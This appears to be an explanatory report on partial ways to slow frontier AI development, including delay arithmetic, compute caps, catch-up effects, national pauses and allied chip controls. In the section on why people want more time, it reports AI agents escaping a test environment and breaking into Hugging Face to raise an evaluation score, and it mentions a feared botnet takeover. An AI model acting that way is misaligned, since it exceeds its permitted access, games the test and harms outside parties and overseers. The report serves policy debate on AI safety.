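# Slowing frontier AI without a worldwide halt: the partial measures and how much time they buy

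## What a partial slowdown is and why it is considered

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead that work in late 2026, and several Chinese companies follow some months behind. A partial slowdown is any restraint on this work that covers less than the whole world, or that slows development without stopping it. It can be a law in one country, a ban on selling certain chips abroad, a limit on new data centers, or a rule that a company must wait before using a new model to help develop the next one. Some supporters think such measures are the right amount of caution. Others would prefer a binding worldwide halt but support partial measures because they see no prospect of one.

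### What frontier AI development consumes

To build a frontier model, a company runs very large numbers of specialized chips in data centers for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Companies also use this computing power, called "compute", to serve customers and run experiments that help researchers decide what to try next. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, described the industry as having found "a way to turn energy into compute, and compute into intelligence". His remark accompanies *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open statement by employees of AI companies.

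Restricting any of the inputs to AI development can slow it, and chips get the most attention. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, named advanced chips and the tools for making them as the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they ran short of chips. Still, chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, so a government can count them and block their sale.

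Chips need electricity, and a data center needs a grid connection and usually permission to build, so a utility or a town council can delay it. Researchers are scarce, and governments influence where they may live and work. Algorithms, the methods that turn compute into capability, are much harder to restrict because they spread through published papers and people who change jobs, but a government can still limit the experiments companies use to discover new ones. Investors supply much of the money for all of this because they expect later revenue, and a law that makes AI products less profitable or lawsuits more likely weakens that expectation.

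A shortage of one input can hold back a developer that has plenty of the others. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says the race would be much tighter if China had the chips to go with its talent and energy.

### Delay, lead, leakage and catch-up

Four terms recur in arguments about slowing AI, and invented figures make them easier to hold apart.

The *delay* from a measure is how much later a given capability first appears anywhere in the world because of it. Suppose that, without a new law, an AI system that can shut down a national power grid without human help would first appear in January 2028. If the law moves that date to July 2028, the delay is six months.

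A country's or company's *lead* is how much sooner it reaches a capability than the next country or company does. If an American company would build the grid-attacking system in January 2028 and the nearest Chinese company in October 2028, the American lead is nine months.

*Leakage* is the part of a slowdown that is lost because development continues, or speeds up, outside the reach of the measure. For example, a twelve-month ban in the United States might delay an American company's finish from January 2028 to January 2029. If a Chinese company still finishes in October 2028, the world gains nine months and loses three to leakage. If American researchers move to China during the ban and help the Chinese company finish in July, the gain shrinks to six months.

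*Catch-up* is faster progress after a restraint ends. Suppose a company is ten months of work away from some capability when a worldwide one-year ban begins. During the ban it keeps buying chips and thinking about algorithms, and when the ban ends it needs only five more months. It reaches the capability after seventeen months instead of ten, so the twelve-month ban delays it by seven months. Writers on the subject often call the stored-up potential for faster progress an "overhang".

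### Why some people want more time

People want more time mostly because they worry about alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Many researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expect very powerful systems to arrive before anyone has solved it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as believing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards are in place.

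Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development depends on "capability restraint", progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risk. Less restraint is necessary if safety research moves quickly. Without a way to measure how dangerous a model is, nobody can tell when to apply restraint or lift it.

Two developments in the summer of 2026 made the question of a slowdown pressing. The first was that AI systems began to do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. People fear that if this research feeds on itself, a process called recursive self-improvement, capabilities will improve faster than anyone can study them. The second was an accident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) got out of a test environment and broke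 into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

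People disagree about how much time would be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A measure that yields six months therefore looks substantial to someone who shares Amodei's estimate, but at best a beginning to someone who shares Lifland's.

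### The employees' statement and Amodei's essay

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then outrun human understanding and control. They also said that every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, both technical and legal.

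Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the employees wanted a pause or slowdown to be possible later and did not ask for one immediately. Some headlines suggested a broader request. The 1,134 people who had signed by July 28 included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. By September 19, 1,386 people had signed. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence and also signed, warned that pacing works only if countries do it together and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

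On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which had shown him what a misaligned group of agents would attempt. The damage was small because the agents' abilities were limited, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

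He used to think differently. He writes that the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models of that year could not deceive or act on their own in any coherent way, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Models in 2026 can do both, so researchers now have something to study.

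His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he also proposed a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

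Under Amodei's plan, training continues, but companies take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders confirm that they have. In the November essay, which Lifland quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are too great to forgo, and that safe development is possible. If Anthropic came to believe that safe development was impossible, he says, it would stop. His concern about authoritarian states also limits how far he would slow down. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows, because any further delay would let China pull ahead.

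Other company heads replied within hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, agreed too. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters and lists Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a dissenter.

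Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the proposal's attack on commercial racing but objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

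### Why a worldwide halt looks out of reach

A halt that binds everyone would need at least the United States and China, and in late 2026 neither government is asking for one. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Donald Trump responded to the company heads, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported that he accepted the need for some regulation without giving specifics, and that he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. A day later, CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quoted him as writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the companies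 in a post quoted by Superville and Tang that if they did not want superintelligence, they were free to agree among themselves not to build it.

In Congress, Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, wanted "some guardrails" but did not want the United States to lose its edge, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for action to slow the pace. Superville and Tang noted that neither named concrete steps. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

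China's government reacted with hostility to how Americans had framed a slowdown. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. His complaint leaves room for talks on other terms, but it doesn't indicate that China would accept a halt.

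These statements reflect what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries would rather slow down together than race. Continuing still looks better to the United States, because it can gain a decisive advantage if China slows and would fall behind if it slowed while China continued. China can reason the same way, so both race. Agreement becomes possible when each side can see whether the other is complying and can respond if it is not. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's idea of a joint pause as requiring laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop under the same conditions and with effective verification.

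Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, told American television that mutual slowing "should be easy" if Chinese developers came to the same conclusions. Amodei is less hopeful. By Parekh's account, he considers a joint ban on AI for bioweapons feasible, a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement on the edge of possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon.

### Three standards for judging a partial measure

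If a full halt is not an option, the most obvious way to compare weaker measures is by how long they delay dangerous capabilities. This delay can differ greatly from how much a measure inconveniences companies. For example, a rule that keeps a new model from customers for three months costs its developer revenue, but if the developer uses the model during those months to build the next one, dangerous capabilities may arrive hardly any later.

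Delay is worth little unless people do useful work in the time gained, so partial measures can also be judged by how much of that work gets done. The work includes alignment research, better protection against theft of models, training for evaluators, and public debate about what AI should be allowed to do. Amodei's remark about bacteria implies that a month gained late, when researchers can examine models close to the dangerous ones, may be worth more than a month gained early. Some measures also slow the useful work. Alignment researchers need compute for their experiments, so a limit on all research compute would slow them too unless it exempted them.

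A partial measure also changes the chance of a stronger agreement later. Inspectors and chip-tracking methods set up for a national rule could serve an international one. Lifland argues that an early American pause would show China that the United States was serious. But a weak measure might satisfy the public and so reduce pressure for a stronger one, or it might antagonize China, whose consent matters most. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the United States gained a lasting advantage.

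These standards can conflict. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China to lengthen the American lead, then use some of that lead to work on safety. The policy could lengthen the delay but also make Beijing less willing to negotiate. Someone who expects a year or two to be enough may accept that tradeoff. Lifland, who thinks safety needs many years, far longer than the American lead, has to give more weight to the effect on a later agreement.

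## How a slower input turns into months of delay

The delay that a partial measure buys depends mainly on how far it slows progress and how long it lasts.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a dangerous capability is T months away, and a restraint holds progress to a fraction s of its normal speed until the capability arrives. Work that would have taken T months now takes T/s months, so the delay is

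T/s − T = T(1/s − 1).

If the capability is 12 months away and progress runs at half speed, the work takes 24 months and the delay is 12.

Now suppose the government lifts the restraint after R months, before the capability has arrived. In that time developers get through as much work as they would normally do in sR months. They have lost the rest, so the delay is

R − sR = R(1 − s),

less any catch-up. With the capability again 12 months away, six months at half speed yield three months' worth of progress. Nine months of work remain, the capability arrives after 15 months, and the delay is three.

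| Speed under restraint (s) | Delay if the restraint stays until the capability arrives (T = 12) | Delay if it ends after six months (R = 6), before catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 months | 0.6 months |
| 0.75 | 4 months | 1.5 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 3 months |
| 0.25 | 36 months | 4.5 months |
| 0.1 | 108 months | 5.4 months |

A temporary restraint cannot delay anything by more than its own length, however severe it is. Cutting speed from a half to a quarter of normal adds two years to the delay if the restraint stays in place, but only a month and a half if it ends after six months. Keeping speed at a half and extending the six-month restraint to a year would add three months.

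The formulas work even if progress is not steady. T can account for AI speeding up AI research, as long as the restraint slows every stage by the same factor. The formulas also assume that the restraint reaches every developer near the frontier. If it misses some, leakage has to be subtracted from the calculated delay.

### How compute sets the speed

Estimating s is harder. Halving one input rarely halves progress, because a company still has its other inputs and can use the scarce one more carefully.

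AI companies need compute at several stages of developing a model. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, point out that the training run behind a released model is only the last step. Before it, a company runs experiments at various sizes, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. A researcher who thinks of a new algorithm has to train a model with it to find out whether it helps. With less compute, she can run fewer of these tests, or only smaller ones.

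Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has proposed a simple formula for this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software here means anything that lets a company get more capability from the same amount of compute, mainly algorithms and data. The exponents measure how strongly software progress responds to each input. One percent more research compute speeds up progress by about 0.45%, and doubling both labor and research compute doubles its speed.

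If a law cuts a company's research compute to a tenth but the company keeps all its human researchers, progress slows by a factor of 10^0.45, or about 2.8, so s is about 0.35. A capability that was 12 months away arrives about 22 months late if the law stays in force, or about four months late if the law ends after six months.

If AI does all the research, a tenfold cut in compute also removes nine tenths of the labor, because AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. The loss of labor slows progress 3.5 times and the loss of experiments 2.8 times, which together slow it tenfold. The delay for the capability 12 months away rises from 22 months to 108. Companies in late 2026 are somewhere between these cases, and the more research they automate, the more a given compute cut slows them. But automation also brings the capability closer, and a smaller T makes the delay from a given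 slowdown shorter.

### Models that follow progress over time

Greenblatt's formula gives the speed at one moment. That speed changes as AI improves and takes over more of the research, so forecasters use simulations that keep recalculating it. They are especially interested in "takeoff", which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined as the time between AI that outperforms a company's best programmers and AI with wildly superhuman abilities.

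The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that forecast in December 2025. A user supplies a forecast of compute and human labor, and estimates of how fast software is improving, how strongly it responds to more experiments and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the simulation, AI first automates coding, then "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. Recursive self-improvement follows, but it can still slow down if ideas run short or researchers have to wait for experiments. The model gives dates for milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and for broadly superhuman performance.

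A stripped-down rival makes the machinery easier to see. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), software efficiency S grows at the rate

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β),

where L is human labor, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. If AI does 90% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, and the effect is the same as having ten times as many of them. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and compute, and a higher β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. The automated share f depends on C × S, a measure of how capable the best AI is. A compute limit therefore slows progress twice, by reducing experiments and by postponing automation.

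The weak point of all such models is their inputs. The AI Futures Project based many of its parameters on public evidence but set many others by judgment, and it lets readers change them to see how the dates move. The results depend heavily on the current rate of software progress, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of this rate almost tenfold. It adds that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

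### What a tenfold cut would do

Forecasters have used a modified AI Futures Model to simulate a tenfold cut in research compute. In the median simulation, progress slows by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. These figures fall between the 2.8 and 10 that Greenblatt's formula gives, but an important difference is that the simulation also counts the compute for final training runs.

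The simulation measures capability by "effective compute", which is training compute weighted by the quality of the software in use at the time. This total, E, grows by F × S each year, where F is the rate at which the company uses training compute and S is its software efficiency. Older models of AI progress multiply all the compute a company has ever used by the efficiency of its newest software, which gives poor answers when compute suddenly falls. If the modeler cuts the accumulated total to a tenth, the company seems to lose abilities that its best AI model still has. If the modeler leaves the total alone, each new algorithm seems to improve training runs that finished years ago.

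With the new method, the growth of capability falls tenfold on the day of the cut, because the company is training at a tenth of the rate. It then partly recovers. Researchers go on improving software, more slowly than before, and each unit of training compute becomes more productive. Progress eventually settles at N times slower than it would have been, where

N = 10^(β/(1 + β)) × r^(1/(1 + β)).

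Here r is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If they get harder to find very quickly, software cannot make up for the missing chips and the slowdown is the full factor of ten. If they hardly get harder to find, the slowdown is just r. With Greenblatt's 2.8 for r and 1 for β, N is 5.3.

A lasting sixfold slowdown would delay a capability 12 months away by 60 months. At the ends of the interval, the delay would be 30 and 84 months. A cut that lasted six months would cause a delay of a little over five months, not counting any later catch-up, because the slowdown is most severe at the start.

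The 12-month figure comes from a simulation comparing a company that loses nine tenths of its compute with one whose compute stays frozen. An unrestrained company would keep adding chips, so the restrained one would be even slower by comparison. The method also assumes that the company never has to train a new model from scratch, which would take especially long with few chips. On the other hand, a cut two years before the Automated Coder slows progress only by a factor of about five. The forecasters' estimate of how software progress responds to experiments comes from a poll of AI researchers, and an error in it would also affect N.

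### When compute grows more slowly

Many measures would leave companies with the chips they have and make it harder to get more. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker studied this case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025). They used METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

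In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, and ideas may get harder to find. After a transition of some months, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of total compute. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon, so s equals 0.5.

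To check part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation left after they allowed for differences between models and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for inefficient training. However, the line flattened somewhat at the top, and the comparison covered only two families. They do not consider the evidence decisive.

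Their forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because developers make more of the progress towards them after the slowdown begins.

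These delays depend on the assumption that experiments rather than researchers limit progress. If so, a million AI researchers would achieve little without more chips, and software could not improve at a runaway pace on a fixed stock of compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes such runaway improvement. They also consider adding human labor, and find that the result holds if labor grows in step with compute.

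*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organization Forethought, models what happens if compute stays constant after AI has automated AI research. The simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress, at the recent pace, would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years of progress would. If progress can speed up this much without more compute, stopping compute growth alone might come too late to cause much delay. A large cut in the compute companies already have would still slow both the experiments and the AI researchers.

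### How much of the recent acceleration is due to AI

Evidence on which case is closer to the truth came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

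The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to rely unusually heavily on METR's judgment, especially for its tentative estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

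If that estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through both better software and more training compute. If each contributes half and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need experiments to improve software. If labor and experiments matter equally and experiments do not increase, tripling software progress takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine times, and she raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

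Earlier that year, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a fourfold speedup of labor was very unlikely at that point, and that he would radically shorten his forecasts if he believed it.

Tadepalli thinks the 80% figure leaves out an important factor, extra compute for experiments. If AI lets researchers test ideas faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration, but the compute for experiments could still have grown. If researchers became K times as productive and Anthropic also gave them K times as much compute, Greenblatt's formula would attribute only 55% of the resulting speedup to AI. That would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to 44%, with 36% due to compute and 20% to other causes.

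Anthropic may not have raised research compute by that much, perhaps because extra chips had become very expensive. The company would have had to buy them or take them from customers and training runs. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about two and a half times with every doubling. He also accepts that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra compute because only AI had made it useful. In that case, the disagreement is partly about how to assign credit.

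How much a compute limit slows progress depends on whether research compute has grown along with researchers' productivity. Suppose Anthropic's software progress has become 2.5 times as fast. If research compute had stayed on its old path, Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers became 5.3 times as productive, and a rule holding compute to that path would have changed nothing. If compute rose in step with productivity, researchers became only 2.5 times as productive, and the same rule would have held the speedup to about 1.7. The estimate for a 15% cap on research compute also depends on this relationship. Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favors restricting research compute. A cut deep enough to switch off the AI researchers would slow Anthropic in either case.

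The acceleration may also have less to do with AI research assistants than either side supposes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in mid-to-late 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The likely cause was a new way of training models to reason step by step. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration of the whole frontier to April 2024 and also connects it with reasoning models. Anthropic showed no speedup at that time, so it may have gone through the same change a year later. This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies. It would also make a further doubling less likely, since a company can adopt a training method only once. However, METR saw evidence that is not available to outsiders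 and found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, so the public trend alone can't settle the question.

### How developers catch up

The formula for a temporary restraint gives the delay before the company makes up any lost time. In the example with six months at half speed, the company had nine months of work left at normal speed when the restraint ended. If it then works at 1.2 times normal speed, it finishes in seven and a half months, which cuts the delay from three months to one and a half. At 1.5 times normal speed, it finishes in six months and there is no delay.

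AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written in the GPT-4 period, compares two scenarios. In one, the level of progress developers could reach keeps rising during a pause, and they jump to that level when the pause ends. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so each month of pause causes a month of delay. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between. The length of the delay depends largely on what developers can accumulate during the pause.

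Chips are the most obvious thing to stockpile. If a rule limits training runs but lets companies go on serving customers, they can keep using the revenue to buy chips, then switch those chips to research on the day the rule ends. A measure that keeps anyone from making or powering the chips leaves no such stockpile. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on compute, so if compute jumps back to its old path, the time horizon also returns to its old path after a transition. If compute only resumes its old rate of growth from a lower level, the delay is permanent.

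Developers can also accumulate ideas while their chips are restricted. In the simulated tenfold cut, the restrained company relies more on software to reach any given capability. With a sixfold slowdown, its software is 10/6, or about 1.7, times as efficient as an unrestrained company's would have been at the same capability. If it gets its chips back, it will at first progress about 1.7 times as fast as normal. The advantage fades because the company has already used some of the ideas it would otherwise have found later.

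Some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A company under a cap on training runs might collect several such methods and gain from all of them when the cap ends. But it would struggle to identify them, since small tests show little benefit. AI Impacts doubts that a company barred from large runs could find many more algorithms by moving staff to algorithm research, because if that worked, the company should already have been doing it.

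Several things keep developers from fully catching up to where they would have been without the restraint. They learn from each generation of models how to train the next, so a company that skipped one would probably make worse use of a huge training run. Better models bring in revenue, investment and talented staff, and a restraint delays all of these. It also delays the help that AI gives to research. A company that could not build a better AI researcher during the restraint has to work without one afterwards, and the more progress depends on such help, the less the company can catch up just by having waited.

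A restraint may end suddenly if a law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival's breakthrough. Companies could then use everything they have saved all at once. AI Impacts suggests planning for the end from the beginning, for instance with a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually, or with safety tests that replace the ceiling. A sudden end would do more harm than the loss of a few months, because two years' worth of progress arriving at once, after two years without any, would give researchers no time to study the intermediate models and society no time to adapt to them.

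### When a slowdown would do most good

AI Impacts argues, much as Amodei does about the models of 2023, that extra time helps safety more when dangerous capabilities are close. By then researchers also have a clearer idea of what dangerous models will look like, and governments may be more ready to act. Someone who accepts this would save the slowdown for that period, especially since a country can give up its lead only once. A late slowdown also leaves developers less time to catch up before they reach the dangerous capability.

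By contrast, a restraint that stays in place gains more time the earlier it starts. If it halves the speed of progress, the delay equals the time that was left when it began. A government that starts 24 months before the dangerous capability would have arrived gains 24 months, and one that starts three months before gains three. For the later start to be as useful, each month it gains would have to be worth eight times as much as a month gained by starting early.

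Waiting is also risky because nobody can tell reliably how much time is left. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The acceleration began around October 2025, but the public did not see METR's estimate until 13 months later. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation from that estimate leads to superintelligence within a year. If a government waited for proof of danger and then spent a year on legislation, the law could easily take effect after the capability already existed.

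One way around this is to tie the restraint to what models can do or, as a waiting period does, to each new model. Nobody then has to pick a date in advance. A trigger based on capability needs tests that can still distinguish a dangerous model from one that is only strong. METR notes that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks.

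## Moratoria and compute caps by one country or a group of allies

A national moratorium on frontier training is the bluntest partial measure. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe four ways the United States could slow its own AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. They think the government could order this pause with almost no preparation.

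### How a national pause would work

Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing the pause by requiring each company to use all its compute to run existing models for outside customers. Auditors wouldn't have to make the difficult judgment of whether an experiment makes models more capable, because companies would have no compute left for experiments of any kind.

Other designs ban models by size or ability. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, proposes to stop work on general models that have more than 10^12 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), use more than 10^25 computing operations in training, or are likely to outperform GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The last condition would catch small but dangerous models, though PauseAI admits that a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. Today's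 frontier models all outperform GPT-4, so a government acting now would have to set a higher threshold or, as Lifland and colleagues propose, forbid any improvement on what companies already have.

Lifland and colleagues would check compliance by placing auditors inside the companies, with the same access as employees. The auditors could come from independent organizations, a government agency or even rival companies, and whistleblowers could report what the auditors miss. Taps on a data center's network would show more directly what the chips are doing, but might expose customers' data. Giving an agency the power to compel audits may require an act of Congress.

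The ban applies to training because a finished model is much harder to control. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can fit in about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Governments that start a moratorium after a company has trained a dangerous model therefore have to police the use of that model as well.

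The all-customers rule has two serious drawbacks. It would halt alignment experiments at the companies, and the companies could spend their revenue on chips to use once the rule ended. Lifland and colleagues treat the pause as a stopgap until the government can replace it with rules that allow some training, such as limits on the share of compute that goes to research. If catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough away, they would consider skipping the pause and starting with those rules.

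### What ends a pause

A pause with a fixed end date is the easiest kind to write into law, but a short one may stop very little. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarizes a debate held later that year, reports that the debate's organizer could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause. Most participants thought companies already needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run.

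PauseAI would instead keep the ban until there is broad agreement that developers know how to align AI of any capability, which could take decades. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate, warned that temporary moratoria can become permanent, as the ban on aboveground nuclear tests did. A single country is more likely to lift its ban too early, since it can't keep one for decades while its rivals continue.

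Some participants therefore favored a "surgical" pause, which starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts almost as long as the country's lead. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at about four to eight months. They expect China to need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers would no longer have newer American models to distill or algorithms to copy. By that estimate, an American pause that ended when China caught up would gain about a year at most.

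A government can also set the conditions for slowing down before any company meets them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed in 2026 that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute to safety research or to serving customers. IFP hopes that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on this plan, since someone who thinks no company will reach a threshold loses little by accepting the plan.

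### What allies could withhold from outsiders

A group of countries can use the AI chip supply chain to slow others down along with itself, which a single country usually can't do. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced ones. Their circuits are so small that etching them requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Japan is among the countries that supply silicon wafers, manufacturing equipment and other inputs. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the supply chain's value.

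Countries that control these points could refuse to sell outsiders new chips, the machines for making them, or time on chips in the coalition's data centers. MIRI points out that outsiders' existing chips would also lose value as they wear out and become obsolete. The coalition could also refuse to buy AI services from outside companies, so that they would not profit from looser rules.

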